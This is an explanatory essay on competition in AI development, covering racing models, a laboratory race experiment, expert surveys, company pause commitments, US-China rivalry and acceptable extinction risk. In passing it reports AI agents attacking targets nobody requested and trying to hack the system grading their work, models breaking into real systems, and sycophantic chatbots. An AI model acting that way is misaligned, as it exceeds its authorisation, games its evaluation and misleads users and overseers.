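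In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by contrast, Fudenberg and Koh model companies that can agree to limit their speed, and find that faster safety progress makes restraint easier to sustain. When safety research speeds up, the companies can agree on a higher safe speed, so each gives up less by keeping to the agreement. In Gan's model, companies choose a speed once and cannot make such an agreement. Better safety research may therefore do more good once competitors can restrain each other. Even then, racing remains possible if the danger is low enough, however fast safety research goes.

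### Countries instead of companies

The three companies in Gan's model compete for customers under one government, which could in principle impose a common rule. Countries have no government above them that could do this. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a second country that starts six months behind and learns about safety half as fast. If both countries race, the chance of catastrophe is 80 percent. If the leader limited its own companies to using 0.06 percent of their compute for research while the follower kept racing, the follower would overtake it after about 14 months. The best constant speed that keeps the leader ahead uses 2.5 percent of its compute for research and leaves a 57 percent risk, more than half of which comes from the follower. A national rule therefore lowers the risk by 23 percentage points, compared with 69 when there was no foreign rival.

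A pause in both countries would reduce the risk more. If they stopped capability research for a year but continued safety research, the risk would fall to 27 percent. A two-year pause would reduce it to 7 percent, but only if the danger ends everywhere once the first country completes the dangerous period, for example because its AI can protect the whole world. If the follower's AI remains dangerous until the follower has completed the period too, the risk after a two-year pause is 79 percent, almost the same as in a race. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth, and the choice between them affects the risk more than the length of the pause does.

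Governments may also have less riding on leadership than companies do. A company's survival may depend on commercial leadership, but a government also cares about whether its citizens live long and comfortable lives, which doesn't require being first. This makes π smaller in the hurdle formula. With two countries and Gan's other values unchanged, the hurdle is 6.5 percent a month if leadership makes up 80 percent of what is at stake, and 1.25 percent if it makes up 10 percent. A government would therefore accept far more delay if it saw second place as a disappointment than if it expected second place to mean being conquered.

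In Gan's model, competition speeds up the development of AI but limits its adoption. Racing companies have 45 percent of their compute left for customers, compared with 95 percent under the common rule. Hospitals, offices and ministries could therefore use more than twice as much AI at any given time under the rule, although it would be less advanced. The extra use adds no danger in the model, because the hazard doesn't depend on how widely people use AI, and compute grows at the same rate however much the companies sell.

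## Do people, companies and governments behave as the models predict?

The models of racing assume that competitors weigh the danger against the prize and choose whatever benefits them most. Real people may be more careless or more considerate. There is little direct evidence and, like the models, it mostly concerns developing AI rather than adopting it.

### A laboratory race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, published July 2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of strangers played two companies racing for technological supremacy. The researchers recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. In each round, both players chose either Safe, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. A race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth and each later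 round, so the expected length was nine rounds.

Whoever got furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each. In each round, players also earned 1 point each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If only one chose Unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of that player's choices that were Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 percent, someone who chose Unsafe half the time faced a 30 percent risk.

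The expected earnings in this table follow from the rules for a race of nine rounds.

| Maximum risk | Unsafe choices from round 2 on | Points each if both always choose Safe | Points each if both always choose Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 59 | 61 |
| 60% | 56% | 59 | 27 |
| 90% | 56% | 59 | 7 |

When the maximum risk is at its highest, 90 percent, two reckless players end up with almost nothing. But a player still has a strong incentive to choose Unsafe once against an opponent who always chooses Safe, because that single choice wins the whole prize at a risk of only 10 percent and raises the player's expected earnings from 59 to about 99 points.

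People were no more careful at 90 percent than at 60 percent, although the researchers had predicted before collecting data that they would be. Each person's appetite for risk, measured separately with coin-flip gambles, didn't predict their behaviour in the race either. The difference of about 8 points between the 10 percent group and the others is hard to interpret. The researchers added that group later, and South Africans made up 69 percent of it but only 23 percent of the 60 percent group. The 8-point difference is no longer statistically significant once the analysis allows for nationality and other personal characteristics.

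The clearest pattern was that people copied their opponents. A participant's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe, which would raise a 50 percent chance to about 70 percent. But the size of this effect is uncertain. Another analysis in the paper accounts for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. In that analysis, an opponent's Unsafe choice raises the odds by only about a third for someone who has just chosen Safe, and the result falls just short of statistical significance.

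The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe choices, is weaker. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often if both players had just chosen Safe, but this was significant in only one of two versions of the analysis. After a player's own Unsafe choice, the estimated effect was the reverse, with players who were behind choosing Unsafe less often. These results are hard to interpret partly because choosing Unsafe is how players get ahead, so reckless people are often in front. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and they warn against reading them as cause and effect.

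It's unclear how much this experiment applies to governments. Both players always had a rival, so it can't show whether competition makes people take more risk than they would alone. Each player also risked only their own earnings, whereas in the models of a catastrophic race, a disaster kills the loser too. People might be more reckless when somebody else bears part of the risk, or more careful because they don't want to hurt anyone.

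The players couldn't talk, make agreements or ask advisers, and they played for only the price of a coffee. But they could immediately see every move their opponent made, which governments usually can't. So better information about rivals may not be enough to keep a race safe, at least when the race is short and the winner takes nearly everything.

### What experts expect from competition

Many AI experts regard competition as one of the most serious dangers of the next few years. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks, in three rounds between September and November 2025. After each round, the experts saw anonymous summaries of one another's answers and could revise their own (the Delphi method). One risk was "competitive dynamics", meaning a race to develop, deploy and apply AI for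 strategic or economic advantage, so it covers adoption as well as development.

The experts gave competitive dynamics an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, level with dangerous AI capabilities and AI-enabled weapons at the top of the list. They estimated a 16.6 percent chance that competition would lead to catastrophic harm by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as they were. With pragmatic, cost-effective precautions, the estimate fell to about 7 percent, one of the largest reductions for any risk.

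Some of the written comments suggest why it fell so far. One expert thought that AI companies could ease the race fairly easily by founding a joint insurance company and using it to police each other, since none of them wants an AI version of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. The expert was less sure that anything similar would work between countries.

"Catastrophic" here includes harms far less severe than "existential" ones, such as a million deaths or a financial loss of 100 billion dollars. The panel may have been unusually worried, because people volunteered for it and rated only the risks they knew well. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. Many of the experts probably know the models of racing, so their agreement with those models isn't independent confirmation.

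### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic is the best-documented case of a company changing its safety policy partly because of rivals. It had publicly committed not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) repeats that commitment. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, describes it as a commitment to pause if the company couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the commitment with a list of measures it would take regardless of what others did and a stricter list that it recommended for the whole industry but would not commit to following alone.

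Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, describes a collective action problem: if one developer paused and the others did not, those with the weakest protections "would set the pace". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

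Besides competition from rivals, Anthropic (2026) said it made the change because its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and because the political climate had turned against regulation. Some of the strictest safeguards might also be impossible for one company to build alone. The research organisation RAND had judged that protection against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require government help.

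Rivals have demonstrably affected Anthropic's willingness to make binding commitments in advance. That competition has also made its models less safe would be a further inference. Anthropic said in its July policy that the situation it fears, in which a careful company pauses while careless ones race on, had not yet arisen. It also kept its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons.

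Some promises in the July policy do depend on competitors. They mostly concern "highly capable" models, which could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or roughly double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no rival will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lapses if Anthropic stops believing it has a significant lead. If all rivals at that level have strong safety measures, Anthropic will match or exceed them, delaying if necessary.

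The first promise closely resembles the result in Armstrong's model, where a leader is as safe as its lead allows. The second resembles what the experiment's participants did, as they were more likely to choose Safe if their opponent had. Neither promise applies if a careless rival is close behind, which is when the models predict the most danger. Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in that situation.

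In its safety framework of April 2025, OpenAI addressed careless rivals more directly, saying that it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully add to the overall risk. These conditions limit when OpenAI could relax its requirements to keep up with rivals, but OpenAI itself would decide whether they were met.

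In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called for slower progress, and the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed within a day. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin, a former US Treasury official, sees this as a prisoner's dilemma in which no company wants to slow down without some assurance that the others won't take advantage. He adds that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares at valuations above a trillion dollars, and that AI stocks fell after the calls for restraint.

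This is an outsider's reading of the incentives and doesn't establish what the executives were thinking. Some of the facts also don't fit it well. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said safety concerns would delay his company's share sale, and in November Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks.

### Governments that point to a rival

The day after Anthropic called for restraint, reporters asked President Trump whether the industry should slow down or face regulation. He answered that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins AI wins". House Speaker Mike Johnson said he wanted some safety measures, but that losing America's edge to China would threaten national security. ABC7 San Francisco reported both remarks in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026).

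These statements show that American leaders use a rival as an argument against regulation, but not that they would regulate AI if China were far behind. In the same conversation, Trump said that "negative forces" were warning about "things that won't happen". Someone who thinks the danger is imaginary has little reason to slow down, with or without a rival. The same difficulty arises in Gan's model, where optimism about the risk can look like a response to a prize.

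There are domestic explanations too. ABC7 San Francisco notes that even narrow attempts to regulate the technology industry have failed in Congress over the years. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, also describes Congress as divided and inactive, and thinks significant safety legislation is unlikely before a major incident. Unlike Trump and Johnson, House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries called for immediate action to slow development.

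American policy hasn't been uniformly hostile to safety measures, either. September's White House Accord, for example, includes safety audits. Later in the autumn, Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, at a summit in Shenzhen and said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails". He gave no details, and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, added only that the leaders didn't want AI to be autonomous in major military actions. Such vague statements are weak evidence that the two rivals can restrain each other until they lead to rules that somebody can check.

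### Restraint despite competition

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit misuse. The Next Web reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. One might expect China's companies, which are behind, to cut corners to catch up. Moonshot instead gave up measurable capability for safety, in a skill on which governments and researchers compare Chinese and American models.

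Moonshot made only a limited sacrifice. Its previous model had scored 33 percent, so the new one was still much better at hacking. A lower hacking score probably also drives away few customers, and the model went on to lead the open-weight rankings. Even so, the case suggests some safety measures hardly slow a company down. In Armstrong's model, every precaution lowers a team's score by the same amount, but a real company can start with those that slow it down least. Removing the material during training also suits open-weight models, because users who strip out the other safeguards would still have to retrain the model on the missing material.

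Other Chinese companies have become more careful too. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, lists several recent steps:

- Tencent published an 81-page safety document for its Hy4 model, including independent tests of extreme risks, a first for a major Chinese AI company.
- DeepSeek paid outsiders to assess whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control.
- Zhipu carried out security reviews and then released the weights of GLM 5.3 in stages.
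- Alibaba added safeguards to its latest flagship model and kept the more powerful version closed.

They started from a low base. Thorbecke cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and mid-September 2026, which found that only 3.6 percent, or about 31, came with a safety report from the developer. Publishing a report also sets a developer back much less than a delay does, and Alibaba may have kept its best model closed for commercial reasons. But the change is the opposite of what a simple race to the bottom would produce.

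Part of the pressure comes from the Chinese government. It plans a law covering the whole life cycle of AI, and in September it added loss of control to the risks in its AI safety framework. Thorbecke, a Bloomberg columnist who is sceptical about summits, points out that the Communist Party has its own reason to keep machines under control, since they could otherwise threaten its grip on power. The party would have this motive even if it distrusted the United States and didn't care about people abroad. But the motive would do little to stop China from making dangerous use of AI that it can control.

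Companies also copy each other's safety measures. Anthropic introduced its first safety framework in 2023 and says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months. It also says that such frameworks helped shape laws in California, New York and the European Union. Anthropic has an interest in claiming influence, but the order of events fits the experiment, in which both caution and recklessness spread from one player to the other.

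Customers can also reward safety. A bank that lets AI agents handle payments wants agents that follow instructions, and a company whose product harms people may have to pay damages. These incentives work best against frequent, visible failures. A model that behaves well for years and then causes a catastrophe would satisfy its customers until then. One expert in the survey by Saeri and colleagues points out that nobody could collect damages after human extinction. The product customers like best also isn't always the safest. Another expert blames competition for chatbots that tell users whatever they want to hear.

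### Two earlier races

Two accidents in the race to the Moon seem at first to support the models. In January 1967, a fire during a ground test killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1. Gene Kranz, a flight director at NASA, told his staff afterwards that they had cared too much about the schedule. Three months later, the Soviet Union launched Vladimir Komarov on Soyuz 1, although earlier uncrewed test flights of the Soyuz spacecraft had gone badly. The parachute failed and he died.

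The response to the accidents fits the models less well. NASA stopped crewed flights after the fire and didn't resume them when the Soviet Union launched Soyuz 1. The Soviet Union then stopped too. Neither country sent anyone into space again until October 1968, so both gave up well over a year during a race that each badly wanted to win. Both learned from their mistakes. They could do so because the accidents killed four people and left both space programmes intact, whereas nobody could correct the mistakes that led to an existential catastrophe after it happened.

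The race to develop a COVID-19 vaccine went differently. In August 2020, Russia approved its Sputnik V vaccine before large-scale trials had shown that it was safe and effective. In September, nine Western vaccine makers promised to wait for the results of their own large trials before seeking approval, even though thousands of people were dying every day and the first companies to succeed could expect enormous sales. Pfizer and BioNTech tested theirs in a trial of about 44,000 people and got emergency approval in the United States in December.

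Besides good intentions, the companies had practical reasons not to skip trials. They all needed approval from the same few regulators, so skipping a trial would not have got any company to market sooner. They also knew that many people would refuse a vaccine they didn't trust. In Gan's terms, the regulators imposed something close to a common rule, and the prize for being first was worthless without their approval. Governments also competed to vaccinate their populations quickly, but most of them waited for the trials.

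Some adoption of AI resembles the vaccine race, since a health ministry can demand trials before a hospital uses AI to choose treatments. Military adoption is closer to the race to the Moon, because it is more secret and has no outside regulator that both sides must satisfy. An air force that fields an autonomous weapon too early might learn from an accident, as NASA did, unless the accident starts a war.

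## Can one country's speed make others safer, and its restraint endanger them?

If a reckless country is close to building powerful AI, people everywhere may be safer if a careful country gets there first. The careful country could spend part of its lead on safety research and share its defences with the rest of the world. If it held back, a more dangerous AI might arrive first. This argument works only if the careful country's speed prevents more danger than it adds.

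### A careful leader and a careless follower

Suppose a careful leader and a careless follower are equally likely to build powerful AI first, and only the first AI matters because it determines what happens afterwards. If the leader's AI has a 10 percent risk of causing a catastrophe and the follower's has a 30 percent risk (invented numbers), the total risk is the average, 20 percent.

Now the leader speeds up. It skips some tests, which raises its own risk to 15 percent, but its chance of finishing first rises to 80 percent. The total risk in percent is

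0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 30 = 18

Everyone is slightly safer, even though the leader's AI has become more dangerous. But the follower may take fewer precautions to keep up. If its risk rises to 45 percent, the total risk is 21 percent, which is higher than if the leader had never hurried. The leader's hurry increases the total risk whenever the follower's risk exceeds 40 percent.

| | Leader's risk | Follower's risk | Chance that the leader is first | Total risk if only the first AI matters | Total risk if both AIs matter |
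|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody hurries | 10% | 30% | 50% | 20% | 37% |
| The leader speeds up | 15% | 30% | 80% | 18% | 41% |
| The leader speeds up and the follower cuts corners | 15% | 45% | 80% | 21% | 53% |
| The leader holds back | 5% | 30% | 20% | 25% | 34% |

The last column assumes that the follower still finishes its AI and that this AI is just as dangerous as if it had come first. Under those assumptions, finishing first protects nobody, and the leader makes everyone safer by holding back. The case for speed therefore requires the leader to use its win to reduce the danger from later AIs. Its AI might defend the world against them, or its government might force the follower to stop. The follower would probably expect to be forced to stop, which is one way such a race could lead to war.

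For speeding up to reduce the total risk, the follower also has to be much more dangerous than the leader. If the follower's risk were 15 percent instead of 30, speeding up would raise the total from 12.5 to 15 percent. Governments and companies are poor judges of this because each tends to think it is more careful than its rivals.

It's hard to predict whether a follower would cut corners on safety. In Armstrong's model, a follower that falls far enough behind has no reason to try to overtake. In the laboratory race, however, people tended to answer an opponent's risky move with one of their own.

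Any number of countries can adopt AI at once, so the last column is usually the better guide to adoption. An exception is when early adopters help a careful company win foreign customers who would otherwise have bought something less safe. The careful-leader argument is mainly about development, though.

### Defences that other countries can use

A leader can also protect people abroad by giving them better defences. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude had written machine-checked proofs about the security of 123 open-source libraries, ready-made code that many programs share. Unlike a test, which covers only the inputs somebody tried, a proof can cover every input within stated limits. One of the proofs shows that certain test programs can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Claude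 also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

Verifying software used to be slow work. Experts needed about 20 person-years to verify seL4, the core of a small operating system. Now anyone who uses the 123 libraries can benefit, including people in countries with little AI of their own.

Speed matters because defenders need time to repair software before attackers get equally good tools. If open-weight models are six to seven months behind in cyber skills, defenders have about that long, and a larger lead would give them more time. But the company that creates the lead also creates the skills attackers will later use. Anthropic notes that AI can now easily find and exploit the bugs in most software.

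The proofs are a real but narrow benefit. Each covers only the properties somebody chose to prove, and organisations still have to install the repaired code. Proofs don't help against an engineered pandemic, or against a misaligned AI whose owner has given it access to everything it needs. They are more a reason to use existing AI for defence than to hurry towards stronger AI.

### How long can a leader wait?

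A leader that is far enough ahead can be both careful and first. How far ahead it must be depends on catch-up time, the time a follower needs to reach the capability of a leader that has stopped. In Gan's model in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a follower that is six months behind takes twelve months to catch up, twice its lag.

This is because the follower gets most of its progress from the leader, a process Gan calls diffusion. It could include reading published research, hiring the leader's staff, stealing secrets, or training a model on a stronger model's answers (distillation). Once the leader stops, the follower gradually runs out of things to copy.

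In a simplified version of the model, call the gap between the two countries 100 points. While both are moving, the follower gains about 17 points a month, of which it copies 13 and works out the rest for itself. Copying closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it brings in less and less after the leader stops. After six months, 31 points still remain, and closing them takes another six months. The general formula is

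catch-up time = ln(1 + u) / δ

Here ln is the natural logarithm, δ is the share of the gap that copying closes each month (about 0.13 in this example), and u is copied progress divided by the follower's own progress when the leader stops (about 3.9).

Gan takes the twelve-month assumption from the AI Futures Project and calculates that copying would then have to supply about 80 percent of the follower's progress. That share would be 94 percent if the follower were only four months behind and still needed a year, and 58 percent if it were eight months behind.

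Nobody has measured how much of a follower's progress comes from its own research. A follower that kept pace entirely through its own research would catch a halted leader in six months, or in 4.4 months if it also had as much compute as the leader. Parrack estimates that China has about a ninth of America's compute. In the model, research speed rises with the square root of compute, so a follower with that much would do its own research at about a third of the leader's pace. In Gan's closest cases, the follower catches up in 7.6 and 9.1 months. If the United States halted, its lead might therefore last less than a year, even if China is six months behind.

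A leader that slows down without stopping can stay ahead indefinitely if it advances at least as fast as the follower can through its own research. In the model, that takes only 0.86 percent of the leader's compute. But using more compute than that can lower the risk of catastrophe, which is 72 percent at about that speed and 57 percent if the leader uses 2.5 percent of its compute. The slower leader is less dangerous itself, but the follower spends much longer close behind it with powerful AI and little safety knowledge, and accounts for 59 of the 72 percentage points.

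### Why some limits backfire

A limit that makes the leader's own AI safer can make the world more dangerous. Gan compares several rules that a leading country might impose on its own companies while the follower races:

| What the leader does | Risk if the first country to finish ends the danger everywhere | Risk if the follower stays dangerous until it finishes too |
|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 99% |
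| Caps the risk per month | 97% | 99% |
| Lets researchers use only older models | 87% | 97% |
| Pauses for a year and gives all compute to customers | 71% | 96% |
| Puts 25% of compute into safety, taken from customers | 57% | 99% |
| Uses 5% of compute for research and 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
| Pauses for a year and moves research compute to safety | 29% | 94% |

The cap on monthly risk would lower the total risk from 75 to 65 percent if there were no foreign rival, but with a follower racing, it raises the total from 80 to 97 percent. The cap slows the leader most near the end, when the models are most capable and each month is most dangerous. The follower then draws close, and for a long time two countries have extremely dangerous AI. The follower's contribution to the total risk rises from 13 to 47 percentage points. The rule about older models has a similar effect, because most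 of the delay it causes also comes late in the race.

A pause at the beginning avoids this problem. The leader stops while its AI is still relatively weak, spends the year on safety research, and restarts with more chips and knowledge. Pausing alone lowers the risk to 29 percent, almost as low as the 27 percent if both countries paused for a year. In this model, a leader can greatly reduce the risk on its own, provided that it stops early and finishes first.

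That result depends on several conditions. The pause uses up the entire lead, so the leader has no time left if anything goes wrong. If the race took 36 months at full speed instead of 18, the best pause by the leader alone would still leave a 49 percent risk. If the follower remained dangerous after the leader finished, the pause would lower the risk only from 99 to 94 percent.

The leader also has to use the pause for safety research. If it gave all its compute to customers during the pause, the risk would be 71 percent instead of 29. This matters for any country that hopes to become safer by stopping research and using its existing AI more widely. In the model, the wider use does no harm itself, but it takes compute that could have gone into safety research.

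Sharing that research can matter as much as doing it. Suppose the follower stays dangerous until it finishes, but adopts half of the leader's progress on safety. If the leader pauses for a year, this sharing lowers the risk from 94 to 47 percent. If the leader races instead, it has less safety progress to share, and the risk falls only from 99 to 94 percent.

A government could also try to lengthen its lead by slowing the follower. Halving the rate of copying, for instance through better security, would extend catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months. If the leader used the extra time for a longer pause, the risk would fall from 29 to 18 percent. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, as limits on chip sales might do, would extend catch-up time to 13.3 months and lower the risk to 24 percent. Gan leaves out what these measures would cost and whether the follower would retaliate.

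### When one company slows down

A single company has less room to slow down than a country, because its closest rivals may be only weeks behind. In Gan's model of three companies, if one cuts research from 50 percent of its compute to 0.06 percent, the level a common rule would set, the other two cut theirs only to 35 percent. The risk falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction the common rule would bring. If the company cuts its research to 10 percent instead, the risk is 68 percent, compared with 52 percent if all three do the same.

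When one competitor is almost out of the race, the other two slow down because each now wins about half the time instead of a third, and so has more to lose in a catastrophe. Speed also has a stronger effect on their chances of winning, but the greater potential loss slightly outweighs this. However, if commercial leadership is worth less than three times a company's ordinary business, a small slowdown by one company makes the others speed up.

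Amodei's two essays in the autumn of 2026 are the most prominent attempt by the head of an AI company to slow down without giving up the lead. The September essay cites faster progress and a recent incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that graded their work. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet.

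He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. Researchers can learn more from today's models, and he believes an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. He proposes independent evaluators inside every company, common limits among companies in democracies, and as much coordination with authoritarian governments as possible. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for the others.

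But he also limits how far democracies may slow down. In a passage quoted in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), he says that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world". American companies can therefore slow down only by as much as they are ahead. That conflicts with his hope for an extra year or two, since the American lead is about three to nine months. The rest would have to come from a longer lead or from an agreement with China.

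In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei argues that a careful leader makes others safer through a "Race to the Top", in which a company adopts a good practice and its rivals copy it to compete for staff and customers. For example, he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says that those companies then almost always become more interested in it. He says that the term doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, but he admits that a company can influence others more if it is ahead, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

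This argument is more modest than the one about finishing first, and it could hold even if the follower finishes too. But the evidence for it comes mostly from Amodei's own experience, and from practices a company can adopt without losing its place in the race. Amodei still rejects stopping or pausing AI development.

Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the delay was mainly meant to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, and no incident had prompted it. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

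*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives a much smaller figure for the effect of Anthropic's delay. The AI Futures Project's model suggests that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic put off one training run but continued its research, including much of the work that leads to stronger AI. The estimate also leaves out what Anthropic gained in security, which might matter more than the short delay if it prevents a theft.

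Lifland is more enthusiastic about waiting periods, during which a company may not use a new model to help build the next one. The project's estimates are medians with wide ranges:

| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, which Anthropic is trying | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days, which Amodei proposes as law | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

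These estimates assume that the waiting period lasts throughout the race, and the second row also assumes that it applies to every small improvement. In both rows, much of the delay comes late, a pattern that raises the total risk in Gan's model, whose rule about older models is similar to the waiting period. A waiting period that applied only to American companies could therefore increase the risk if a Chinese rival kept racing close behind. A short one might do little harm, and the danger would be smaller if China were further behind or adopted the same rule.

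Lifland disagrees with Amodei mainly about how much time safety requires. He thinks it would take many years of slower progress to make the risk very small. If he is right, a country with a six-month or even a two-year lead can't make the world safe just by using that lead well. He would have the United States pause its AI research as soon as possible to show China that it is serious, then negotiate. If that failed, he would have it resume research as slowly as it could without losing to China. Amodei's approach is more convincing if researchers can solve most of the problem in a year or two, but nobody knows whether they can.

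### Is a Chinese lead the greater danger?

The case against slowing down usually assumes that AI would be more dangerous in Chinese hands. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei called the argument that China would jump ahead if America slowed down "absolutely correct", though he was looking for a way to avoid having to choose between slowing down and staying ahead. In *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) thinks Amodei's September proposal fails to avoid that choice, and sides with President Trump's view that winning matters most.

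The actual delay helped countries trying to catch up only slightly, if at all. Six weeks is about a quarter of a six-month lead, but two to three days is less than 2 percent. Anthropic's American rivals also kept working, so the US lead probably shrank even less. A delay of a year or more would matter much more.

Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but doubts that a Chinese lead would be as dangerous as Amodei says. He asks what China would lead in, since one country might have the best model while the other had AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals, and these advantages could have different effects. A few months' lead on a test isn't enough to build drones, which also require minerals, factories and trained engineers. To threaten other countries, China would need a lasting advantage that worked outside the laboratory and that its opponents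 couldn't counter.

This is a good objection to treating any lead as a disaster. It is less convincing if AI soon speeds up its own development and weapons design, because a small lead might then grow quickly. Even so, only permanent dominance would be an existential catastrophe, and an American monopoly could become permanent too.

Bauschard also argues that Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI in general may escape human control while seeming to treat Chinese AI as an obedient weapon. This criticism is only partly fair, because Amodei says that Chinese projects would risk losing control of AI and would threaten democracies even if they kept control. He gives less support for the claim that American companies are "carefully preventing" a loss of control. The incident that alarmed him most involved an American company, and Anthropic's own models have broken into real systems.

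*Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, from the newsletter ChinAI, argues more broadly that Anthropic is more confident in its beliefs about China than the facts support. The evidence on Chinese safety is mixed, since few Chinese releases have come with a safety report but several leading companies became more careful in 2026. Figures like 30 percent for China and 10 percent for the United States would be hard to justify from that record. Anthropic also competes with the Chinese companies whose access to chips it wants to restrict, which is a reason to check its claims but doesn't make them wrong.

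In May, Anthropic argued that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by closing gaps in export controls and stopping Chinese companies from distilling American models. It said such a lead would also help efforts to work with Chinese experts on safety. According to The Decoder, it warned that a neck-and-neck race would erode safety standards. The warning fits Armstrong's model, in which a larger lead makes the leader more careful. Slowing rivals also has an advantage over speeding up, because the leader doesn't have to skip any tests.

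It could still make China more hostile. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry rejected Amodei's September essay, in which he asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that America's aggressive approach could start a conflict and undo progress towards global safety rules.

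Bauschard cites a more specific warning from a 2025 FP Analytics report. If Chinese leaders believed that American companies were about to build AI as capable as people, they might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or sabotage the American effort before it was too late. The lead that gives American companies time to be careful could therefore persuade China to attack. That danger is probably greatest if the lead is large, growing and visibly military, and smaller if the United States devotes it to safety research and defences that China can use too.

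## How much extinction risk would AI's benefits justify?

A single decision-maker that governed the whole world and wanted the best for everyone would have no rival that could overtake it, but it would still have to decide how much extinction risk AI's benefits justify. The highest chance of extinction at which it would use the AI is its acceptable-risk limit. Published limits range from far below 1 percent to well over 90 percent, mainly because researchers disagree about how much better life could get and how to count people who aren't born yet.

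### Growth against survival

The best-known calculation comes from the Stanford economist Charles Jones (Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*). Using AI makes consumption per person grow at a rate g, but each year of use carries a risk δ of ending the world. The decision-maker chooses T, the number of years to use it. If humanity survives, consumption rises from c₀ to c₀ × e^(gT) and stays there. The chance of surviving is e^(−δT), so the aim is to make this as large as possible:

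e^(−δT) × u(c₀ × e^(gT))

Here u is utility, which measures how good a year of life is at a given level of consumption, and death counts as 0. One more year of use raises consumption by g but brings a chance δ of losing everything. Let v be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Another year of use is then worthwhile as long as

g > δ × v

Jones puts v at about 6 for the United States, because a year of life there is worth around $250,000, judging by the value economists place on preventing a death, and average consumption is around $40,000. He sets g at 10 percent, five times the historical American rate, and δ at 1 percent. Another year of AI is then worthwhile as long as v is below 10.

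The value of life rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and extra money matters less to them. With logarithmic utility, in which every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, v rises by 1 each time consumption grows by a factor of about 2.7. Raising v from 6 to 10 therefore requires consumption to grow 55-fold, which takes 40 years at 10 percent growth. By then the chance of extinction has reached 33 percent.

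If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead, AI is worth using only while v is below 5. It is already 6, so the best choice is never to start. The formula also gives the cases in between:

| Yearly risk | Years of use | Consumption multiplied by | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 140 | 1.2 million | 50% |
| 1% | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 1.5% | 7 | 1.9 | 10% |
| 1.67% or more | 0 | 1 | 0% |

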